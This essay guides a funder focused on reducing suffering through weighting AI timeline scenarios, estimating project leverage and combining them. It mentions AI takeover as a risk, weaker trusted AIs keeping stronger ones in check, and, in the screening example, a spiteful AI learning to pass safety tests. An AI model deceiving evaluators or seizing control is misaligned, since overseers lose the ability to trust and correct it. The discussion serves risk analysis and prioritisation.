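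- **Medium:** they become fixed in 3 to 12 years.
- **Long:** they become fixed after more than 12 years, or never.

Decisive systems are those powerful enough to shape the long-term future whatever anyone else does. Their objectives are fixed once nobody can change them. The count of years starts on the day the funder first sets the weights. Some interventions will have closing dates before or after the objectives are fixed. For example, the campaign for digital minds could continue for years after developers permanently fix an AI's objective of obeying the law.

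To turn a published forecast into a scenario weight, the funder has to adjust for both its conditions and its event. Suppose Adviser A gives a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher within three years if nobody slows AI down. The funder thinks there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the 90% to 30%. The overall chance is then

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Now suppose that if such an AI arrives within three years, there is an 80% chance that the decisive objectives also become fixed in that time. The chance is below 100% because people might keep the ability to retrain the AI. If the objectives can't become fixed any other way, the short scenario's weight is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. All these numbers are invented to illustrate how a 90% forecast can support a scenario weight of only 60%.

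### Combine the forecasters

Suppose Adviser A splits the remaining 40% into 30% for medium timelines and 10% for long ones, while Adviser B expects slower progress. The funder trusts them equally and averages their weights. These weights are also invented.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Adviser B | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Equal-weight average | 40% | 40% | 20% |

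The funder should average the advisers' probabilities, not their median dates. If one adviser's median were 2028 and the other's 2050, the average would be 2039, a year both might think unlikely.

Trusting the forecasts equally is a reasonable start because nobody has a long record of accurate AI forecasts. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance. It also describes a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without agreeing.

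More recent results are a reason to give somewhat more weight to forecasters who expect fast progress. Todd found that over the last 18 months, you would have done pretty well by assuming that what AI company leaders predicted six months out would take six to 18 months. If the funder trusted Adviser A twice as much as Adviser B, the weights would be about 47/37/17.

Forecasters who agree may also be relying on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest reason for their new dates, and it changed many other people's forecasts in the same week. If ten advisers shortened their timelines because of that report, the funder should count their forecasts as much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

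### Update the weights

Suppose three years pass and the objectives of the decisive systems are still open. The short scenario is now impossible, so its 40% goes to the other two in proportion to their weights. Medium rises from 40% to 67% (40 ÷ 60), and long rises from 20% to 33% (20 ÷ 60).

The funder should also now trust Adviser B twice as much as Adviser A, because B had given an 80% chance that the short window would pass without the event, while A had given only 40%. Counting B's remaining weights (62.5/37.5) twice as heavily as A's (75/25) again gives an average of 67/33.

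The funder can update before the three years are up. If the 40% was spread evenly over that window, half of it is ruled out once 18 months pass without the forecast event. That leaves 20%, 40% and 20%, which rescale to 25%, 50% and 25%.

New evidence can also make the short scenario more likely. Suppose the funder set the weights before METR's report and thinks such a report is twice as likely under the short scenario as under either of the others. Doubling the short scenario's weight of 40 gives 80, 40 and 20, which rescale to about 57%, 29% and 14%. A funder who doubts evidence redacted by Anthropic should use a factor closer to 1. If the advisers had already read the report when they gave their weights, the funder shouldn't count it again.

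### Record takeoff speed with the date

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does AI research. If the decisive objectives become fixed in year 3, AI might have taken over AI research only six months earlier in a fast takeoff, but two years earlier in a slow one. The slow takeoff would give people more time to see problems coming and to use AI systems to help research solutions.

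Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI research is automated later. First, AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these to improve and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on it. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI will take longer both to reach full automation and to advance beyond it.

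Plausible takeoff speeds vary widely. Halstead's August forecast for the AI Futures Project sets a minimum of six months for some simulated takeoffs, to allow for unexpected delays, and a maximum of two, five or ten years for others. The group also made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model, because developers have to train a new AI before benefiting from better software.

The funder can split each scenario weight by takeoff speed. In this invented example, a fast takeoff takes less than a year.

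| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff, or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Medium | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Long | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A funder who treated the timeline and takeoff speed as independent would multiply 40% by 50% and give a short timeline with a fast takeoff only 20%, when it should get 30%. This scenario also leaves people the least time to react.

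### Common errors

Many people plan around a median as if it were certain. If the median closing date is year 5, a project that pays off in year 6 still has about a 50% chance of being in time. Some people have dropped promising projects because most of the benefit would come after the median date, then spent months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. A project may also do some good long before its impact peaks.

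Others mix events, for example by averaging a date for an Automated Coder with one for LEAP's version of AGI, and the result isn't a forecast of either event. A funder can also easily copy a date without its conditions, for example by using Adviser A's 90% directly as the weight of the short scenario.

### Whether to keep forecasting

One campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that further work on timelines rarely changes what anyone should do. In the campaigner's view, people have known for years that the danger is high and close enough to act on, and a campaign for a pause makes sense on almost any timeline. A plan that changes with every forecast is probably too fragile, the campaigner argues, and constant discussion of timelines frightens newcomers without giving them anything to do.

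A critic agreed that people plan too much around a single year but argued that better forecasts are still useful. Many of the people who will make the most important decisions don't yet expect powerful AI within a decade, and evidence about timelines has already helped persuade some people in government.

The campaigner's argument works better for a pause than for the funder's choice, because the funder is comparing projects that take months to decades to produce results, and the weights can change their ranking. thezvi adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 superintelligence would leave, or if it has no fallback when AI takes longer. But a funder who would choose the same projects whether the short scenario had a weight of 20% or 60% has little reason to pay for another forecast.

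## Estimate what each intervention is worth if AI comes early or late

The scenario weights measure only how likely each timeline is. To decide where money would do the most good, the funder also needs to estimate each project's leverage, which is the expected effect of a given amount of work if a particular timeline scenario turns out to be true.

A less likely scenario can add more to a grant's expected value if the grant has more leverage there, meaning it would prevent more suffering. People often confuse leverage with probability. An adviser who thinks AI will probably arrive within three years may conclude from that alone that the money should go to work that pays off within three years. But a grant might prevent 1 unit of suffering in the short scenario and 5 units in the long one (invented figures). With weights of 40% and 20%, the short scenario contributes 0.4 units to the grant's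 expected value and the long scenario contributes 1.

The funder should estimate leverage in each scenario as if that scenario were certain, to keep leverage separate from the scenario's weight. A training programme that would finish too late in the short-timeline scenario has zero leverage there, whether that scenario's weight is 5% or 60%.

### Why work might matter more if AI comes soon

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists the main arguments on each side. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them contributes more. It is also easier to predict who will build it and how. If AI comes after a long slump and a change of method, it is much less clear what to do about it today.

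Another argument is that danger may be concentrated in the short scenario. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI disaster is 20% in the short scenario, 5% in the medium one and 2% in the long one. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the short scenario accounts for 77% of the total danger.

Delaney also points out that switching from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, because a long timeline leaves time to make a new plan. This argument is good but incomplete. If a training programme takes seven years and the funder first waits three years to see whether the short scenario comes true, the programme finishes in year 10 instead of year 7. That makes it too late only if its closing date falls between those years. But the delay also does harm if the closing date is much later, because a research field that grows by 20% a year and starts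 three years late will be 42% smaller at every later date than if it had started on time.

Trevor Levin quantified the case for focusing on short timelines in a 2026 post subtitled *Why you might want to DIAL in to short timelines*. He started with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. Levin then tripled the weight of the first period and cut the weight of the last to a third, because he expects the problem to become less neglected and harder to target. When the weights are rescaled to total 100%, the years before 2029 count for 44% instead of 15%.

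The multipliers can reverse a career decision. In Levin's example, a master's degree takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45) and starting work at once scores 60. With them, the degree scores about 60 and starting at once scores 87. But Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since he adapted them from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question.

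### Why work might matter more if AI comes later

Some work, such as negotiating a treaty or building a movement, has to happen in stages, and nobody can rush it at the end. Many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks the current US administration won't listen to advice on AI safety should expect policy work to go better later.

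The concentration of danger in short timelines can also be a reason to focus on longer ones. If disaster is almost certain in the short scenario, a grant can hardly change the outcome there, and most of the worlds where it could make a difference have longer timelines. The two arguments assume different levels of risk, and work on an all-or-nothing outcome tends to have the most effect when the outcome could easily go either way.

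Even if an AI takeover were certain, though, a funder could still try to reduce the suffering it causes. So a downside-focused funder has less reason than other people to give up on the short scenario when survival looks unlikely. Delaney's last argument for longer timelines, that they offer a better chance of the very best futures, also matters less to this funder.

Delaney thinks the arguments for short timelines are slightly stronger and tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He adds that people should really weigh their impact across all timelines, and that staff at AI companies should focus on earlier dates than high-school students should. The funder's projects also differ in which dates they should focus on, so a single percentile can't suit all of them.

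### MacAskill and Taylor's three scenarios

The most detailed attempt to compare leverage across timelines is a January 2026 Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, which uses three dates for the full automation of AI research.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds advanced AI first. The rest of the world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on it. AI safety donors are rich from their investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money usefully in time.

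In the 2035 scenario, the leader in AI is probably still American but could well be Chinese. Today's companies may have lost their lead, perhaps after a slump in AI. Governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to systems like today's. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The field has had 20 more years to learn and save, and people may be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour before anything much more capable exists.

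MacAskill and Taylor divide useful work into two kinds:

takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Preventing an AI takeover does little good if a dictator then ruins the future anyway, and work to improve the future after AI arrives does little good if AI takes over first. The value of each kind of work therefore depends on how well other people solve the other problem.

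### What the appendix calculates

MacAskill and Taylor treat the value of a future without AI takeover as the chance of reaching a "near-best" future, which they estimate for each of the three dates. They multiply four probabilities, each of which assumes no takeover and that everything in the rows above it has gone well. They include a fifth factor for anything else that could go wrong, but set it to 1 for every date.

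| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
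| Product as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |
| Product recomputed | 0.210 / 0.275 / 0.157 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Values are good enough if they would develop into the right values after careful reflection. Failures of reflection include locking in values too early and the spread of ideas that corrupt people's values. Failures of bargaining include threats, and rules that stop people with different values from making deals that would benefit them all.

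Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157 (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40), not the published 0.14. On her numbers, the 2035 future is therefore worth 1.75 times as much as the 2045 one, not 1.93 times. MacAskill's 2045 product is off only by rounding, and correcting it raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. Neither correction changes the order of the three dates, but Taylor's long timeline looks less bad than it does in the note.

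Taylor values the future several times as highly as MacAskill does at every date, mostly because MacAskill is much less optimistic about the values of the people who will hold power. He gives some weight to the idea that only people who already sympathise with utilitarianism would pass the test. Yet both rank the 2035 future first. According to the note, the 2027 future is worth less mainly because the risk of extreme power concentration is greater, and the 2045 future is worth less mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's gain influence.

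### Their conclusions, and how far to trust them

A future without takeover is worth more if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, so people working to prevent takeover should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk by more in that case. By the published break-even values, the reduction would have to be 29% larger using Taylor's numbers and 54% larger using MacAskill's. Without rounding the products first, these values are 31% and 56%.

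MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test and so should focus on short timelines. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. Later, funders might also be able to pay for AI workers, which are much easier to hire in large numbers than people.

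For trajectory work, they tentatively recommend long timelines such as 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely then, because more people will have worked on the problem and a slower takeoff lets developers use weaker, trusted AI systems to keep stronger ones in check. But today's AI learns from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to align, and a later kind of AI might not have that advantage.

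The note leaves open whether people could improve the future more on short or long timelines. A later generation will understand the problem better, but the AI safety community may have less influence by then. Many of its members now work at or with the leading companies, and governments or Chinese developers might be much harder to reach. The note mentions digital sentience as a niche concern that developers are more likely to take seriously on short timelines, which matters a good deal for a campaign to protect digital minds.

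The advice to funders doesn't carry over directly to s-risks, because s-risk charities have small budgets and don't need to find ways to spend billions in time. Access to AI companies may matter more than budget size. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans*, many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community.

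MacAskill and Taylor call their work a rough research note and several of its numbers "illegible guesses". They had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, then changed their minds, partly because of China's growing influence. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines best. The funder should, as they do, consider the two-part formula more important than the estimates.

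### What changes when suffering is the measure

MacAskill and Taylor measure value as the chance of a near-best future. Any future that falls well short counts for almost nothing, whether it is dull but painless or full of torture. A downside-focused funder cares mostly about the difference between those last two futures.

The funder can replace the note's formulas with one for expected suffering:

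E = p × A + (1 − p) × B

where p is the chance of AI takeover, A is the suffering expected if AI takes over, and B is the suffering expected if it doesn't. Work can reduce E by lowering p, A or B. Lowering p helps only if A is larger than B. If human rulers would cause more suffering than the AI that displaced them, preventing takeover would make things worse by this measure.

The note has no category for work that lowers A, such as removing spite from AI systems so that any takeover is less cruel. This work is worth p times the reduction in A. If takeover is more likely on short timelines, then, other things being equal, work on A is worth more on short timelines and work on B is worth more on long ones.

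Taylor's first factor, the chance of avoiding extreme power concentration, may help estimate B. Her figures imply a 24% chance of extreme concentration in the 2027 scenario, 20% in 2035 and 25% in 2045. MacAskill's imply 19.9%, 13.5% and 19.9%. If a tiny ruling group is one of the more likely sources of mass suffering, the 2045 scenario could have the lowest expected good and still have the most at stake for a downside-focused funder. This is an inference from their numbers, since neither of them estimated suffering.

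The table gives an example that uses Taylor's figures and roughly matches her three dates to the short, medium and long scenarios. In this example, extreme power concentration without takeover leads to 100 units of suffering on average, takeover leads to 50, and any other future leads to 1. These amounts and the takeover chances are invented.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover (p) | 30% | 20% | 10% |
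| Chance of extreme power concentration if there is no takeover | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| Suffering expected without takeover (B) | 24.8 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| Suffering expected overall (E) | 32.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 |
| Stakes, relative to the medium scenario | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |

The medium scenario, which has the best prospects in Taylor's model, has the lowest stakes here. The long scenario has the highest stakes if takeover would cause less than about 29 units of suffering, and the short scenario does if takeover would cause more.

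The stakes in this example are close together, and a gap of four or five percentage points between two guesses is weak evidence that they differ. A funder who distrusts the gap could set all three stakes to 1 with little effect on the comparison. A larger gap would need a better reason, such as evidence that one scenario is much more likely to put a sadist in power.

Taylor's reasons for her estimates are more useful than the totals. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. Together these add about 19 percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration. China adds 5 points (10% × 50%). By 2045, the American contribution has fallen to about 2.5 points (35% × 7%), while China's has risen to 25 (50% × 50%). These sum to more than 27%, although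 her total is 25%.

So reducing the risk takes different work in each scenario, even if the total risk hardly changes. Internal checks at American AI companies address most of the danger in the short scenario and very little in the long one. A small Western charity probably has much less influence over who would control AI in China. The comparison depends heavily on the 50% figure for China, which is a guess.

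### Estimate leverage for each project

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table with interventions as rows and timelines as columns, and looking for interventions that do well in every column. To fill in each cell, the funder can estimate the share of a scenario's expected suffering that $1 million of work would remove, then multiply it by the scenario's stakes. The shares below are invented and are in millionths. They leave out any harm the projects might do, which the funder would need to subtract before ranking the projects.

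| Project | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work on what AI systems aim for | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 1 × 1.1 = 1.1 |
| Campaigns to change social norms | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 8 × 1.1 = 8.8 |
| Keeping cruel people from power | 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 |
| Training researchers | 0 × 1.2 = 0 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 10 × 1.1 = 11 |

The technical work loses value as engineers change their methods, while the campaigns gain from having more time.

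The estimated value of keeping cruel people from power declines if AI comes later, following Taylor's falling estimate for coups in the United States. It declines less steeply than hers because psychologists may have better tests for malevolence by then. This row varies the least of the four, although no project does equally well on every timeline.

The seven-year training programme achieves nothing in the short scenario. In the medium scenario, it has a 5 in 9 chance of finishing in time if every closing date between years 3 and 12 is equally likely. If finishing in time would remove 10 millionths, the programme removes about 6 on average.

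AI could change some of these figures. If takeoff is slow, AI assistants might do in months what would take a new researcher years. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered working on assistants for strategic research, because it expected AI companies to neglect these while building good engineering assistants. Assistants for strategic research would make existing research plans more valuable and might make it less important to train more people.

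### Slowing AI down

A funder could try to change the timeline as well as predict it, for example by supporting a pause in AI development. A pause would give other projects more time. If it moved a closing date from year 6 to year 8, a seven-year training programme that would have achieved nothing could finish in time.

Comparing the short and medium columns is the wrong way to estimate the benefit of a pause. Takeoff is probably slower in the medium scenario partly because each advance is harder to achieve, and a pause doesn't make advances harder. If chips keep improving while companies wait, progress after the pause could be faster than it would have been without one.

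In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Each year of delay also adds about 0.003 percentage points of risk from nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and similar dangers. On these figures, delaying AI by a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

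New technologies such as engineered viruses make this less clear. McAleese uses published estimates that put their combined risk at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, still far less than one point. But the risk could rise sharply when one of these technologies arrives, and a safe superintelligent AI might help people control it. McAleese concludes that delaying AI reduces total risk if these other dangers are small or shrinking, and that speeding it up might reduce total risk if they are larger than AI risk or growing.

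The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligent AI, and that with it medicine could extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The launch is worthwhile for them at any risk below about 97%.

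Waiting can still be better than launching at once. In Bostrom's basic model, AI becomes safer each year, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the risk of disaster falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best wait under his formula is about nine years when the risk starts at 50%. Waiting is worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 32%, so at 20% it is better to launch at once.

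In a more detailed model, safety improves fastest just after developers build a system capable of general intelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself. Bostrom therefore often recommends moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This pause could also help a downside-focused funder, since researchers could test the system for spite and near-miss objectives while they can still change it.

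Neither paper shows whether slowing AI down reduces suffering. McAleese counts existential catastrophes, so he counts a painless extinction the same as a galaxy full of torture. He also assumes that a superintelligent AI aligned with human aims would remove the remaining risks, but an AI could be aligned with a cruel ruler. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations and digital minds for later work, but they would experience almost all the suffering that this funder wants to prevent.

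Suppose that, in the invented short scenario, a year's pause lowers the chance of takeover from 30% to 29%, in line with McAleese's guess. If nothing else changes, expected suffering falls by about 0.25 units under the formula for E. But if the pause also raises the chance of extreme power concentration by more than about 0.4 percentage points, expected suffering rises overall, and nobody can predict the effects of a pause that precisely.

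Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes several that might have such an effect. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military and make coups easier. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a control system that a totalitarian government could take over. Work could also move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.

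He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. It would probably be short, since he thinks any company's lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more risk of militarisation and coups. An international ban with good verification and no military exemptions might avoid some of those dangers, but it is more likely to become permanent.

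For a downside-focused funder, the case for slowing AI down depends on who would enforce the slowdown and who would control AI afterwards. A small s-risk budget looks better spent on preparing for a short pause before deployment, with tests for cruelty ready to run, than on a general campaign for delay.

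## Put the estimates together

For each timeline scenario, the funder now has a weight, an estimate of the stakes, and a rough idea of what each project would achieve. To rank the projects, the funder has to combine these into a single number for each project. The best-known method for comparing good causes is a useful starting point, but it isn't enough on its own because it ignores timelines.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

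People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky introduced the framework around 2013. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses a later version, which turns the three terms into ratios:

importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

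tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the funder multiplies the three, the percentages cancel, which leaves good done ÷ extra dollars.

Suppose vengeful AI systems would cause 1,000 units of suffering, so each percent of the problem solved prevents 10 units. The field working on this spends $5 million a year, so an extra $1 million increases its resources by 20%. If each 1% increase solves 0.05% of the problem, the extra million prevents

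10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10 units.

If the field already spent $50 million, the same $1 million would be only a 2% increase and would prevent 1 unit. This is why neglected problems score well in the framework. All these figures are invented.

80,000 Hours scores each ratio on a scale where two extra points mean the ratio is ten times as large, so people can add scores instead of multiplying ratios. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only if the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100.

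*Evaluation Frameworks* points out that the framework is a proxy for what an extra dollar achieves. It is a poor one for judging the funder's projects, partly because they affect several outcomes at once. A campaign to widen moral concern might help digital minds, help animals and make near misses worse. Each of these is a separate problem, so the campaign has no single "percentage of the problem solved".

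Harm is also hard to represent. A project that increases suffering does a negative amount of good, which a logarithmic scale can't show. If a project has a 50% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 50% chance of causing 8, its expected value is only 1 unit, and a funder looking only at the three ratios could overlook the 8 units it might cause.

Deadlines don't appear in the ratios either. A seven-year training programme could address an important, tractable and neglected problem and still achieve nothing if its closing date is in year 5. 80,000 Hours also says it has no general way to allow for other people's future work.

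*Against neglectedness* adds that the framework doesn't suit work that does little good until every part is finished. A ban on simulating minds that suffer might need ten countries to sign, and if nine signed, developers could move to the tenth. Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish as a field grows, but the framework doesn't account for how fast they diminish, which can differ greatly between two fields with the same budget.

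The framework is still a quick way to decide which problems to examine. To fill in the tractability ratio for a specific project, though, the funder has to estimate what the money would achieve, and that estimate is already the answer they need.

### Rethink Priorities' models

An explicit model estimates the effect of the money directly, step by step. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors, released one in 2023 to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

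The user enters a range of values for each uncertain quantity, such as how much a project would reduce the risk of extinction. The model draws one value from each range and calculates the result. It also randomizes whether critical events go well, so in some runs the project does nothing or backfires. After 150,000 runs, the model shows the spread of results in years of healthy life (or their equivalent) gained per $1,000.

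The runs showed how much of a project's expected value can come from rare, extreme cases. When the model included the distant future, the average for existential risk work kept switching between positive and negative until there had been billions of runs. It took so many because smaller samples can easily miss the extreme cases. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of making an enormous difference, 150,000 runs have only a 14% chance of including even one such case.

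The model also draws each quantity independently of the others, which Rethink Priorities considers a serious limitation. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, existential risk work could be massively harmful in expectation, and the model would not show this. The model also leaves out moral circle expansion, one of the funder's options.

Rethink Priorities (2026) uses a newer model to help divide donations to its Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched in May. At the fund's launch, the model covered eight charitable funds and combined 14 worldviews, each a set of moral and factual assumptions. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, users can now specify how much they expect AI to raise or lower each fund's effectiveness. They can also apply a separate discount in each of six time periods to effects that might fade or whose long-run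 value nobody can judge.

A Rethink Priorities researcher told a reader that the results can depend heavily on whether effects more than 500 years away get any weight, because almost all the value of preventing extinction lies that far ahead. She added that some of the 14 worldviews give the distant future no weight, so those effects don't determine the whole allocation.

Another reader worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that no organisation in the movement is unbiased, so Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions for others to criticise. The funder has a similar problem, since the people who know most about a project often work on it. Someone with no stake in the project should at least check their estimates.

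These models can't rank the funder's projects. The Cross-Cause Fund's model measures work on catastrophic risks in years of life saved, so preventing a painless extinction would score very high and making an AI takeover less cruel would score zero. Rethink Priorities lists digital minds only as a possible later addition.

### Dickens's model, and a costly arithmetic error

Another weakness of simple cost-effectiveness estimates is that a wild guess can outrank a careful estimate just because it is larger. Dickens tried to fix this in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016). For each quantity, the user enters a range that they are 80% sure contains the true value. The model starts from a prior, a belief about how effective projects of this kind usually are, and moves further from it when the estimate is more precise.

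Suppose typical projects achieve 1 unit per dollar, give or take a factor of 10. A careful study estimates that project A achieves 100 units per dollar, give or take a factor of about 3. A rough guess puts project B at 10,000, give or take a factor of 100. Although B's initial estimate is 100 times A's, combining each estimate with the prior for typical projects gives an expected value of about 68 units per dollar for A and 53 for B. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale.

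Dickens's results changed in much the same way. The raw estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times the one for animal advocacy. After the adjustment, the estimate for animal advocacy was twice as high as the one for AI safety research, because it was less uncertain to begin with.

Dickens also evaluated persuading AI researchers to care about animals, which resembles the funder's option of promoting norms inside AI companies. This intervention first came out at least ten times better than anything else. Dickens then found a simple arithmetic error that had thrown off the raw estimate by several orders of magnitude. After the correction, the intervention ranked slightly below AI safety research.

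The inputs had problems too. The model assumed that future people would be a fifth as likely to fill space with maximal suffering as with maximal happiness. After one reader objected in a comment, Dickens cut this to a fiftieth. A downside-focused funder would care about this input more than almost any other. So the funder should ask a second person to rebuild the calculation from scratch, and ask critics to go through the inputs one at a time.

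### The formula

The funder can use a much simpler model with only three scenarios:

expected value of project i = sum over scenarios t of p(t) × W(t) × f(i,t)

Here p(t) is the scenario's weight, W(t) is its stakes, and f(i,t) is the net fraction of the scenario's expected suffering that $1 million of work on project i would avert. Multiplying W by f gives the project's leverage in that scenario.

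The word "net" matters because f has to include the harm a project might do. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) separates the chance that a project has any effect from the chance that the effect is good. One set of assumptions in the talk gives a project a 20% chance of having an effect and a 55% chance that any effect is good. Suppose a good effect would prevent 10 units of suffering and a bad effect would cause 10. Ignoring harm, the project is worth 0.2 × 0.55 × 10, or 1.1 units. Including harm, it is worth 0.2 × (5.5 − 4.5), or 0.2 units, less than a fifth as much.

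### The worked example

The rest of the example compares three projects. Researchers could screen AI training for set-ups that produce spiteful objectives, advocates could promote norms against causing mass suffering, or the funder could pay to build the research field. The figures are invented and replace the rougher ones used earlier. They also allow for the possibility that a project does harm.

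The effects in the table are in millionths of baseline suffering per $1 million. Baseline suffering is the amount expected in the medium scenario if nobody does anything more. All stakes are set to 1.

| Project | Short | Medium | Long | Total with weights 40/40/20 | Total with weights 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening AI training for spiteful objectives | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Norm advocacy | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
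| Field building | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

The 40/40/20 weights are the average of the two advisers' forecasts. With these weights, the total for screening is

0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2,

so $1 million would avert about one part in 240,000 of the baseline suffering. Screening ranks first and field building last.

If the funder moves 20 percentage points of probability from the short scenario to the long one, screening drops to last place and norm advocacy moves to first. Even with the original weights, more than half of norm advocacy's total comes from the long scenario, which has only a 20% chance of occurring.

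The stakes matter less here. With the original weights, the earlier estimates of 1.2, 1 and 1.1 would give totals of 4.7, 4.0 and 3.8, in the same order.

By 80,000 Hours' standard, all these projects are tied, since the largest gap between totals is less than a factor of two. A funder shouldn't reject field building just because its total is 3.6 and another project's is 4.2. The table is more useful for showing which beliefs the choice depends on, such as the chance that AI comes late.

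### How to estimate one cell

Each cell in the table needs an estimate of its own. The funder can usually build it from four factors:

f = chance of finishing before the closing date × chance of adoption × effect if adopted × persistence

For screening in the short scenario, suppose the researchers have a 60% chance of producing usable tests before developers decide how to train the decisive AI systems. If the tests are ready in time, suppose the leading developer has a 25% chance of adopting them.

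If it does, the tests prevent 60 millionths of baseline suffering on average. But a spiteful AI might learn to pass them, and developers would then trust it more than they should. If this adds 10 millionths on average, the net reduction is 50 millionths.

Persistence is the share of the effect that lasts long enough to matter. The developer might drop the tests from a later training run to save time, so the funder sets persistence at 80%. The cell is then

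0.6 × 0.25 × 50 × 0.8 = 6 millionths.

The same method gives the other two cells for screening. These figures are invented as well.

| Factor | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing before the closing date | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of adoption | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Net effect if adopted, in millionths | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Persistence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Result, in millionths | 6 | 4 | 1 |

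With more time, the researchers are sure to finish. But today's companies may have lost their lead by then, which makes adoption less likely. Tests designed for today's training methods may also catch less. In the short scenario, field building has no chance of finishing in time, so its cell is zero regardless of the other factors.

Persistence deserves as much attention as the other factors. Clatterbuck reports that it had an extremely strong effect on expected value in her team's research. A law that Congress overturned after five years was worth much less than one that reduced risk for a century. For the funder, though, five years may be enough if lock-in happens within that time.

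Some harms happen whether or not a project succeeds, so the funder has to subtract them after multiplying the factors. A norm campaign, for example, can provoke opponents even if it fails. If the four factors multiply to 0.8 for norm advocacy in the short scenario, subtracting 0.3 for this opposition leaves the 0.5 in the table.

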